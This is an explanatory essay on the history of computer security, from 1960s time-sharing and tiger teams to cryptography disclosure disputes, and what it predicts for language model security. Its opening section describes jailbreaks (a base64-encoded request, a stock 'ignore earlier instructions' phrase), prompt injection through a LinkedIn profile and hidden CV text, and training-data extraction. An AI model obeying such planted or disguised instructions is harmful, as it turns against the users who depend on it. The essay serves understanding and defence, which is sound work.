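# How computer security became a research field, and what its history predicts for language model security

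## Background: security fields and attacks on language models

Computer security is the study of how attackers make computer systems fail and how to build systems that withstand attack. It grew into a research field between the late 1960s and the 2010s. Since about 2022, researchers, some from computer security, have also been attacking and defending language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several of them argue that they can use the history of computer security to predict what will happen next. How well this works depends on how closely attacks on language models resemble attacks on ordinary software, and in some respects they are not much alike.

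### A lock and a pen

A security researcher tries to make a system break its own rules before an attacker does, and then tries to get the problem fixed. The system can be a physical object as well as a computer. In September 2004, Chris Brennan, a network security consultant in San Francisco, warned an online cycling forum that a ballpoint pen would open an expensive Kryptonite bicycle lock. Wired News tested the claim on a new lock and reported the result in *Twist a Pen Open a Lock* (2004). Four small slits in the end of a Bic pen's barrel helped it fit into the keyhole, and one twist opened the lock.

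A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules. Here it was in the lock's tubular cylinder, a design about fifty years old. Polgreen explained in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Lock* (2004), a New York Times report, that a pen barrel has the right diameter for the cylinder, and that its plastic is stiff enough to hold its shape but soft enough to mould itself into a key. Vending machines, laptop cables and alarm panels used the same type of cylinder, though some versions resisted the trick. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case using a pen barrel as a key. One vulnerability can have many exploits, so a lock that a Bic pen couldn't open might still have opened with some other tube.

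A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what counts as a successful attack. Whether a lock is secure depends on who is attacking it. Kryptonite's New York chain had hardened steel links that nobody could cut by hand, even with bolt cutters, but a thief with a pen could open the lock in five seconds. A Manhattan bicycle mechanic took less time than that when she opened one in front of Polgreen.

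The fix was a different cylinder. According to CNN/Money (2004), Kryptonite at first offered free replacement parts only to people who had bought certain models in the previous two years, with a rebate for owners of older locks. The trade outlet SGB Online reported that the company soon extended the offer to a free exchange for anyone with a tubular-cylinder lock. Owners still had to register and wait some weeks, and if they never heard of the offer, their locks could still be opened with a pen. Software has the same problem, and security researchers call the time between when a fix is released and when users install it the patch gap.

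Brennan's warning also raised the question of whether to publish such flaws at all. Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004), a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, predicted that the case would become "Exhibit 1 in the debate over disclosure of security flaws". A reader of the blog pointed out that in 1992 a journalist and a bicycle thief from Nottingham had shown the pen method in *New Cyclist* magazine, and that a BBC consumer programme had covered it too. Tubular locks stayed on the market for another twelve years. But in 2004, 125,000 people downloaded one cyclist's video within days, shops pulled the locks from their shelves, and the manufacturer changed the design. The exploit had hardly changed, so the response probably differed because a stranger could now show it to everybody else faster and more convincingly.

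The cyclists had no settled way of handling any of this, and for a long time neither did computer researchers. Four things turned the researchers' work into a field. They founded venues (conferences and journals) where people publish attacks and others check them. They agreed on conventions for threat models, so that two papers about the same defence assume the same attacker. Owners of systems began to authorise attacks by red teams, groups that play the attacker to find weaknesses. And researchers and vendors worked out disclosure rules, which set who hears about a vulnerability first and how long everyone else waits.

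### How a language model works, and four ways to attack one

Given a passage of text, a language model computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adds a token, and repeats. It learns to do this through training rather than from rules that people write. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model on an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Pre-training takes weeks or months. In post-training, developers then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise outputs that they do not. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from this stage.

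A company deploys the model inside other software, such as a chat window and perhaps a filter for harmful content. It usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the software places before the user's text. Many companies now also connect models to tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes, or an e-mail account. A model that uses tools repeatedly to pursue a goal is called an agent. It writes a command, the software runs the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command based on that result.

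Researchers were attacking machine learning systems, mostly image classifiers, long before chatbots. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier mentions a 3D-printed object that people see as a turtle but that an image classifier labelled a gun from every angle.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example. A small OpenAI model refused to say what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. When the researchers asked the same question in base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, the model no longer refused. It replied in base64 with an answer that began with "definitely"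 and continued in near-nonsense that was useless as advice.

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The user is normally the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. In 2026 a LinkedIn member added a note to their profile telling any AI that scanned it to address them as "My Lord" and to write in the Old English of the year 900. Tom's Hardware reported that recruiters' automated messages did so. The same technique can be used to deceive, for instance by hiding text in a CV that tells the screening software to approve the candidate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, also counts text that the user types directly as prompt injection, and calls the LinkedIn kind indirect.

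Training-data extraction means recovering a model's training data by prompting the model with specific inputs. Researchers can test for this risk without exposing anyone's secrets by planting a canary, an invented and easily recognised piece of data, in the training set and later looking for it in the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues describe this technique as part of privacy auditing. If a made-up serial number appears in the output, a real telephone number from the same training set might also be recoverable.

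Whether all four belong under the heading of security is itself in dispute, since a jailbroken chatbot may harm nobody's computer.

### No faulty line to correct

These differ from an ordinary coding error, such as the short example in the programming language C that Williams-King and colleagues print. The program sets aside a hundred slots of memory, numbered 0 to 99, and a later line writes a value into slot 100. C doesn't check whether that slot exists, so the value overwrites whatever is stored next in memory. An attacker who can trigger such a write may be able to change parts of the program that should be off limits, and in bad cases take over the machine. Programmers have been making this mistake for decades, but each time, somebody can close that particular hole by finding the line, correcting it and releasing a new version.

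The stop-sign jailbreak has no such line. Both the refusal and its failure under base64 come from the model's weights, which nobody wrote and which researchers can only partly interpret. The developer can train the model on more examples that pair encoded questions with suitable refusals, and this will probably change how it responds to those questions and similar ones. But it gives no assurance about questions disguised in other ways, because a model accepts far more inputs than any such training can cover, as Williams-King and colleagues point out.

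Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that even basic countermeasures, such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching, were hard to apply to machine learning. However, vulnerabilities often arose in the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models. Schneier similarly points out that an intruder who broke into the computer could swap the labels for "gun" and "turtle" instead of printing a turtle that fools the classifier. A deployed AI system contains a good deal of ordinary code, which developers can repair in the usual ways.

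Prompt injection also works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text. SQL injection is a comparable, older flaw. Many websites used to build commands in the database language SQL by pasting in a visitor's words, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's words separate from the command, so that the database never treats those words as a command.

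Vassilev and colleagues call the flaw behind prompt injection similar to the one behind SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. The system prompt, the user's request and the web page being discussed all become tokens in a single sequence, and the model predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritize instructions from the right source. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't create a boundary between instructions and data. An operating system can control a program's access to files with a reference monitor, which checks every access by every program against a list of what is allowed. Language models have no equivalent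 check between one part of a prompt and another.

The two accounts are compatible because one concerns the cause and the other the remedy, which matters more to a developer. David C thinks prompt injection might never be fully prevented, and advises limiting the damage with conventional software around the model. For example, an agent that handles email from strangers should have only the powers its owner would give a stranger.

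### Predicting from one precedent

Researchers already use the history of computer security to forecast language model security, but their forecasts differ. Williams-King and colleagues draw six analogies, one of which compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for software attacks that no defender has seen before. They predict that attackers will go on winning until defenders find more principled methods, because a new attack may take only one sentence, while a new defence takes research and retraining. By their account, a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Their prediction has roughly held so far. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that harmful outputs had become harder to elicit, but that users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps.

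Schneier is more hopeful. Machine learning security reminds him of code-breaking research in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new defences were soon broken, until "eventually the science settled down". He expects machine learning security to settle down in a similar way, though he concedes that machine learning has no mathematical foundation comparable to cryptography's. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) draws another lesson from the past, that defenders once hoped to prevent every attack but later learned to assume that some would succeed and to contain them.

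All three draw on much the same past, so resemblance to it alone cannot settle which of them is right. There is also only one main precedent, so we cannot count how often technical fields that grew up under attack settled down. The best available method is to ask what each development in that precedent depended on, and then check whether that condition still holds.

According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, so the flaw is now rare on websites. The rise in attacks depended on developers building databases into many websites before they had dealt with the weakness. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application in much the same way, so David C reasonably predicts a wave of breaches. The decline of SQL injection depended on a fix that removed the cause.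 Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so this history gives little reason to expect breaches to decline in the same way. They may decline for some other reason, such as tighter limits on what agents can do, but that would need its own evidence.

The main weakness in the analogy between computer security and language model security concerns repair. Much of what researchers know about repair in computer security assumes that someone can locate a fault, correct it and distribute the correction, which often can't be done for a learned behaviour. This affects some parts of the analogy more than others. Conferences can be useful whether or not anyone can repair the flaws presented there, but a rule that gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before publication makes much less sense if no fix is coming.

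People working on AI security are borrowing institutions from computer security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do next. It placed sharing information about incidents second for importance, and specifications for rigorous red teaming second for cost-effectiveness. It also says that older cybersecurity practice alone cannot fully deal with the new threats. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations.

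## 1967–1976: Shared computers and tiger teams

Computer security became a research problem when people who had no reason to trust each other began to share computers. Until the early 1960s, most computers ran jobs in batches. Users handed in punched cards or tape, operators ran one program after another, and users collected the output later. *Security Controls in the ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) described how organisations had protected sensitive work in that period by locking the computer room and shielding the equipment so that nobody could pick up its electromagnetic radiation.

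Time-sharing made the locked room much less useful. A time-sharing computer switches rapidly among several users' programs, so each person at a terminal seems to have the whole machine. Programmers liked it because they could correct a mistake at once instead of waiting hours for the next run. But several people's programs and data were now in main memory together, and only another program, the operating system, kept them apart. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, point out that the users also sat at separate terminals, out of sight of each other and the operators. This arrangement was acceptable to universities but not to armed forces that kept secrets on the machine.

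In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), James Anderson, a computer consultant, explained that the time-sharing systems of the day gave some protection against accidents but virtually none against a user who was trying to break in. It was easy to think that the problem had already been solved, because any time-sharing system has to protect itself and its users from buggy programs.

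### The 1967 conference session

In April 1967 Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US military, chaired a session on computer security at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. His paper *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) included a diagram of a shared computer with its files, switching centre, communication lines and remote terminals, marked with the ways information could leak. A thief could copy the files, and an eavesdropper could tap the lines or pick up radiation from almost any part of the system. An operator could replace the operating system with one that protected nothing. A programmer might leave a private way in, and a maintenance engineer might disable the protective circuits. A user might pose as somebody else or secretly alter the software.

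Ware set out who could attack and by what means, which was about half of a threat model, but deliberately left each installation to decide how serious each danger was. For commercial data, he suggested an economic test in which an outsider spends what the information is worth to them and the owner spends what protecting it is worth.

Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, spoke next and said that programs "must be considered to be hostile". MacKenzie and Pottinger recount several requirements that followed from this. The machine had to stop a program from reading another's memory, which might hold secrets, as well as from writing in it. Commercial machines often stopped only the writing. Some authority had to approve the operating system, so its designers had to be able to show that it was secure. To make this possible,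 Peters wanted to confine the critical code to a few small, well-tested units. He thought a properly designed system would cost perhaps 10 per cent more than a minimal one, which turned out to be very optimistic.

Historians usually date the field from this session, though the speakers were drawing on earlier work that they could not discuss freely. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (Misa, 2016) documents two earlier time-sharing systems, including the NSA's own, RYE. Yost (2016) concludes in *Computer Security, Part 2* that the classified community had begun to confront the problem on these machines, which was why Ware and Peters understood it so well.

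### Two reports for the Pentagon

The Department of Defense also faced this problem when a contractor in St Louis proposed selling local businesses spare time on an IBM mainframe that it used for classified work on a fighter aircraft. The businesses would connect from remote terminals. The department found it had no policy for this. In October 1967 it set up a task force under Ware, which produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), generally known as the Ware report.

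The Defense Science Board task force's main distinction was between closed and open environments. In a closed environment, every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded terminal on a protected line, and existing technology could make a shared system acceptably secure. An open environment includes uncleared people on unprotected terminals, as the St Louis proposal did, and existing technology was not good enough to secure a shared system there. The task force also asked the department to relax its rules, which banned shared systems outright, because nobody could learn to secure such systems without running some. The department classified the report as Confidential, although, according to its foreword, a well-stocked technical library held the same information. RAND did not publish it openly until 1979.

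Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought the Ware panel had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study, which a panel of ten wrote in seven months. Anderson and at least two other members had also worked on Ware's report, so the change of tone between the two reports did not come from a change of people. To keep secrets apart, the Air Force bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran secret work at night with the terminals disconnected, and cleared everybody who used a machine to the level of the most secret file on it. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), estimated that such measures raised the cost of a system by about 40 per cent, or roughly $100 million of a yearly bill of $347 million.

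The panel's other evidence came from tiger teams, the 1970s name for authorised groups that try to break into a system. Every tiger team it knew of had got in. In one case, the user and the manufacturer responded to a successful attack by making more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took between ten and fifteen person-years of work. A second attack then succeeded with less than one person-week of effort. Anderson set out what the panel thought an attacker would have to spend against systems in different states of repair:

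| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As delivered | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws patched | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the operating system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000 or more |
| Redesigned from the start | $10 million | "blocked" |

These are estimates, and the last entry was a hope, because nobody had yet built such a system. The case against patching rests heavily on the one system that a team attacked again after repair. Still, no exercise produced evidence that patching worked, and the panel called it futile for systems that served users with different clearances.

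That judgement depended on the Air Force's threat model, in which a spy with a legitimate account needs to succeed only once. An organization with less to lose might reasonably pay for patches that made attacks slightly harder, as most of the software industry later did.

Anderson also made a more general argument about tiger teams, which holds under any threat model. A team that gets in has found one flaw, and repairing it gives no assurance about the rest of the system. If the team fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure, only that these people, with this much skill and time, did not get in. The argument doesn't depend on the hardware of 1972, and it applies equally to a red team that fails to jailbreak a chatbot.

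The panel wanted the Air Force to stop patching and spend $8 million over six years on a prototype that would be secure by design. Related plans for secure terminals, interim fixes and longer-term research would have brought the total to nearly $30 million.

### Checking every access

The prototype was to be built around a reference monitor. Anderson called anything that acts, such as a user or a running program, a subject, and anything it acts on, such as a file, a printer or a stretch of memory, an object. The monitor's list of permissions can be drawn as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell records whether that subject may read, write or run that object. When an editing program asks to open a payroll file, the monitor checks which user is running the program, looks up that user's cell for the file, and allows or refuses the request.

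The monitor has to meet three conditions:

- No other program can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer that the military used. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But whenever a program needed to read or print something, it called on the operating system, which ran with that check switched off, so the second condition failed. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also already broken in, so it was not tamper-proof either.

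The software part of a reference monitor is called a security kernel. Before kernels, designers added security controls to a finished operating system. With a kernel, they put all the security functions into a small core that runs directly on the hardware, and every other program has to request access through it. Errors elsewhere in the operating system may then crash the machine or lose somebody's work, but they should not reveal secrets. A demonstration kernel that the Mitre Corporation built for the Air Force had about 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. A small kernel also needs few programmers, so it is easier to ensure that none of them plants a trap door, a hidden way around the controls.

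The design assumed that the system had correctly identified each user, that the hardware worked, that guards protected the building, and that encryption protected the communication lines. It also needed a single point that every access had to pass through. The software around an AI agent has such a point, where it can check each of the model's commands before running it, but there is none inside the model.

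### Two rules, and a way around them

A kernel can enforce rules perfectly and still leak if the rules are wrong. At Mitre, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out a mathematical statement of what the rules should be. Their model uses the military's levels, which run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Leaving aside the further compartments for subjects such as nuclear weapons, it has two main rules:

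- A subject may read an object only if level(object) ≤ level(subject). This is the simple security property, or "no read up".
- A subject that can read object A may write to object B at the same time only if level(A) ≤ level(B). This is the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down".

Suppose Anna has a Secret clearance and Boris has none. The computer holds an Unclassified canteen menu, a Secret radar report and a Top Secret war plan. Under the first rule, Anna can read the menu and the report but not the plan, and Boris can read only the menu.

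Now Boris writes a useful sorting program, and Anna runs it. Hidden in it is a Trojan horse, a part that secretly does something else, in this case copying the radar report into the menu file. The program is working for Anna, so it may read the report. If the first rule were the only one, it could then write the text into the menu, and Boris could open the menu and read it. The second rule stops the copy, because the program would be reading at Secret and writing at Unclassified. It could still write to the war plan, which seems odd, but this would reveal nothing to anyone with a lower clearance. (Whether it might damage the war plan is another matter, and these two rules do not deal with it.)

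With paper documents, the military had trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into open files. It could not trust every program they ran in the same way, and inspecting each program for a Trojan horse would have been hopeless. Bell and LaPadula also proved that security, as they defined it, is inductive, meaning that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure as long as every change follows the rules. An evaluator therefore has to check only the kinds of change the system allows, not every possible sequence of changes.

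Real systems needed exceptions, however. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a program that manages printing, which has to read Top Secret documents and also send unclassified ones to an unclassified printer queue. The second rule forbids this. Designers let such programs break the rule and called them trusted subjects. Someone then had to establish that each one could be trusted.

A harder problem was the covert channel, a way of passing information through a system feature that nobody intended for communication. Most shared systems stop anyone from changing a file while somebody else is reading it. The Trojan horse in Anna's sorting program can use this to send the radar report to Boris one binary digit at a time. Once a second, it opens the canteen menu to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0. Boris's program tries to write to the menu every second and records a 1 if the system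 refuses or a 0 if the write succeeds.

Neither program has broken a rule, because Anna's only read an unclassified file and Boris's only tried to write to one. At this speed, sending an eight-character password, at eight digits per character, takes about a minute. Designers could close this channel, but programs that share a machine also affect each other's timing in many other ways. Removing every trace of these effects slowed the system badly for legitimate users. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the builders of one influential kernel settled for slowing the channels to an acceptable rate. The model's guarantee covered only the channels its authors had thought to include.

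### The attack on Multics

Most tiger teams had attacked systems whose designers gave little thought to security. Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with industrial partners, was a fairer test because security had been among its aims from early on. Anderson's panel considered it one of the best starting points for a secure system. The developers' 1967 paper, *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system*, called maintaining privacy in systems that people did not yet fully understand "a large and intricate problem".

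The Air Force wanted to know whether people with Secret and Top Secret clearances could share a Multics machine at the Pentagon. Paul Karger and Schell attacked the system to find out, and published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They began with an ordinary user's access and looked for weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures. To test the hardware, they wrote a background program that regularly attempted operations the processor should refuse. While experimenting with it, they found a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check. In the software, they found privileged routines that did not properly check the memory addresses users gave them, so a user could make a routine read or alter memory the user could not access directly.

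Karger and Schell also described a trap door that an attacker could plant in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The altered compiler would insert a trap door whenever it translated the operating system, and would insert its own alteration into each new version of the compiler. Neither change would be visible in the source code.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure enough for an open environment, but that its design was much better than that of other systems. They thought it could be used where every user held at least a Secret clearance, and that it could be the basis for a more secure system. This was more useful than the usual tiger-team result because they had judged the design as well as breaking the implementation. The break-in alone could not have shown how good the design was, since tiger teams had broken into badly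 designed systems too.

### Principles, and a limit on proof

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained why it is so hard to show that a system is secure. Security is a negative goal, in that nobody should be able to use the information without authority. Showing that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use provides little evidence of this, because ordinary users rarely try to get at information in improper ways.

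No one knew how to build a large system without such flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Designers should keep the protection mechanism small and simple enough to inspect line by line. They should refuse access by default and list the exceptions, so that a mistake in the list will usually lock out a legitimate user, who will report it, rather than let in an intruder, who won't. The system should check every access, and its security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Where practical, opening something important should require two separate keys. Each program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Users should share as little machinery as possible, since anything they share may carry information between them. Protection should also be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

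Engineers still use these principles. David C's advice to limit an e-mail agent's powers applies the principle of least privilege. But the principles are guidelines, and a designer can follow all eight and still make a mistake.

A computer might be able to check the design instead. Saltzer and Schroeder posed a question that is harder to answer than it looks: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking the list of people who may open the file isn't enough, because O'Hara may be allowed to change the list, or to change who may change it, and so on.

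Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general procedure can answer questions of this kind. They modeled a system as a table of each subject's rights over each object, with a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or removes rights, subjects or objects. They asked whether any sequence of commands could leak a given right, meaning put it into a cell that lacked it. They proved that such a system can imitate any computer program, using the cells as memory and the commands as steps, and can be arranged so that the right leaks exactly when the program halts. A procedure that answered the question for every system would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

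The result rules out any single method for deciding whether every system is safe, but it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. The three authors gave a procedure for deciding safety in systems whose commands each make only one elementary change. MacKenzie and Pottinger connect the theorem to covert channels, but it concerns how rights spread under the system's rules. The theorem gave designers another reason to keep those rules simple.

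By 1976 the tiger teams had established that the shared systems of the day were weak, but they had not shown how to build a strong one. Work on kernels and models had produced proposals for doing that, but nobody had yet built a full-sized kernel and shown that it matched its model. Later researchers took up that task through formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs. Also in 1976, the Air Force's computer security work abruptly lost its funding. Schell (1979) imagined a foreign adversary observing that the Americans had developed the security kernel to solve their problem, but that there was no need to worry because they had recently stopped working on it.

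## 1976–1996: Open publication, conferences and the standard attacker

In 1976, the year the Air Force's programme lost its funding, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, for instance by courier. The paper proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's secret key can decrypt it, so strangers can write to each other privately without first agreeing on a secret key. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but still regarded the technique as classified.

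### A letter about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present more. US law treated cryptography as a munition, and Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under the export rules. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

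Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman's two students let him present their papers while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

The government did act against inventors. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

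In May of that year the Justice Department had told the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to seek permission to publish their own ideas. However, Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the opinion was an internal memorandum that bound nobody.

The NSA's fears were reasonable, since it both broke and made codes. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers it couldn't break, notice weaknesses in the ones they already used, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. Wallerstein adds that some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing codes to last until 2030. If somebody published a weakness in such a system, the patch gap could last for decades.

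Hellman conceded in a memo to the university's lawyer that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war. But businesses were now putting valuable and private information on computers, and he thought weak commercial cryptography had itself become a threat to national security. Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter, knew of no early buyers of encryption other than governments and drug dealers, and he went to California to find out why academics cared so much.

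### Review before publication

Inman first wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research. In Corrigan-Gibbs's *Interview with Martin Hellman* (2014), Hellman recalls telling Inman that the courts might strike down such a law, and that angry researchers would "give 100 talks" before they submitted a paper for publication. The agency needed the researchers' cooperation, and neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted the law.

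At Inman's request, the American Council on Education then convened a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary procedure instead:

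1. The author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly, with any changes, cuts or delays it would like and as much explanation as it can give.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

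Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory one.

Accounts conflict on how much researchers used the scheme. Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through it by 1982, a substantial number for a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA objected to two and settled both objections with the authors. Pierce, quoting a book from 1982, when the scheme had barely started, says that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Stanford Magazine reports that the review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because cryptography had acquired so many uses.

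This fits the conditions that Wallerstein identified at the start. The field consisted of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, one agency had the expertise to judge their papers, and few papers caused the agency any trouble. Wallerstein warned that other sciences did not meet these conditions. Cryptography also stopped meeting at least the first one as banks, software companies and many more academics took it up.

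It's hard to say how much harm publication did, because the best evidence would be secret. Inman later said that foreign governments and others adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had feared. Hellman heard something similar from people inside the NSA. Both men were parties to the dispute, but Inman was contradicting his earlier position. He now says he would have wanted good cryptography to reach American companies sooner.

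The NSA also used its influence more quietly, by reviewing applications for research grants and helping to shape the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government approved in the 1970s for banks and businesses. IBM had designed the cipher with a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying them all had 1/256 as many to try as under IBM's design. Inman has since explained that the aim was to protect companies from their competitors but not from a country determined to read their messages, a threat model that the cipher's users had not chosen.

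### Two attitudes to secrecy

The NSA's own staff had a similar disagreement. MacKenzie and Pottinger contrast its communications security staff, who protected American codes, with its newer and less prestigious computer security staff. The first group decided what equipment the government needed, told manufacturers exactly how to build it, and classified the work. They had some reason for secrecy, since even the general design of an encryption device could help an enemy. Computer security depended much more on academics, who had to publish. Yet academics on NSA grants couldn't name their funder, and NSA staff at technical meetings usually had to conceal their employer. This difference in attitudes later complicated the agency's plans for a centre to evaluate commercial systems.

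The two groups also wanted different kinds of assurance. A good cipher made a successful attack extremely unlikely, whereas the designers of security kernels hoped to prove that nobody could get in. George Jelen, an NSA officer, pointed out in 1985 that if they succeeded, there would be "nothing gained from secrecy". He also thought the politics of the day mattered. Communications security had matured during a war that united Americans against a foreign enemy, while computer security was developing after Watergate, when many people feared their own government more.

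Jelen's argument is valid, but nobody has built a system that meets its condition. Covert channels had already shown how much a proof about a model could miss. MacKenzie and Pottinger call it naive to ask whether a proven system needs secrecy. The stronger argument for openness applies to systems that nobody can prove secure, because they need outsiders to look for mistakes.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences review reached a related conclusion about research as a whole. The review found that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

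### Places to publish

Hellman's group had presented its disputed papers at a symposium on information theory, where other talks covered topics such as error estimates in statistics. Work on computer security was also scattered among general computing conferences and journals. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy began in 1980 and the CRYPTO conference in 1981. USENIX, an association of Unix users, held its first security workshop in 1988, and the European conference ESORICS followed in 1990. In 1993 the Association for Computing Machinery started its Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and a workshop held that year later grew into the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

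A specialist conference can change what counts as a result. A security claim is a claim that no attack exists, so a successful attack refutes it, much as a counterexample refutes a conjecture. A general reviewer may see a paper that breaks another person's system as only a bug report, because most computing papers describe building something that works, or works faster. Hall and colleagues write that attack papers were controversial before researchers understood their value, and that security conferences now publish them routinely. They add that reviewers came to expect some insight beyond the break itself, such as a repair or a lesson for other designers.

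General journals also published attacks, including one of the best known of the period, a three-page note in *Information Processing Letters*. The conferences probably contributed most by creating a permanent audience of people who designed systems, broke each other's, and reviewed both kinds of paper. Machine learning researchers later faced the same question about attack papers at their own conferences.

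### Agreeing on the attacker

These reviewers could only compare papers that assumed similar attackers. One convention dated from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military codes, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captured it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system being used". Only the key should have to stay secret, largely because an army can replace a stolen key in a day but may need years to replace a stolen design. In research, the principle also meant that designers couldn't dismiss an attack by saying that real attackers wouldn't know how the system worked.

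In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao supplied a second convention, for protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that computers use to identify each other and agree on keys. The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network, can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages, and may also be a legitimate user with their own keys. But the encryption is assumed to be perfect, so the attacker can't read or change the contents of an encrypted message without the right key. This assumption keeps the analysis manageable, because one can list the messages the attacker can construct at each point and check whether any of them does damage.

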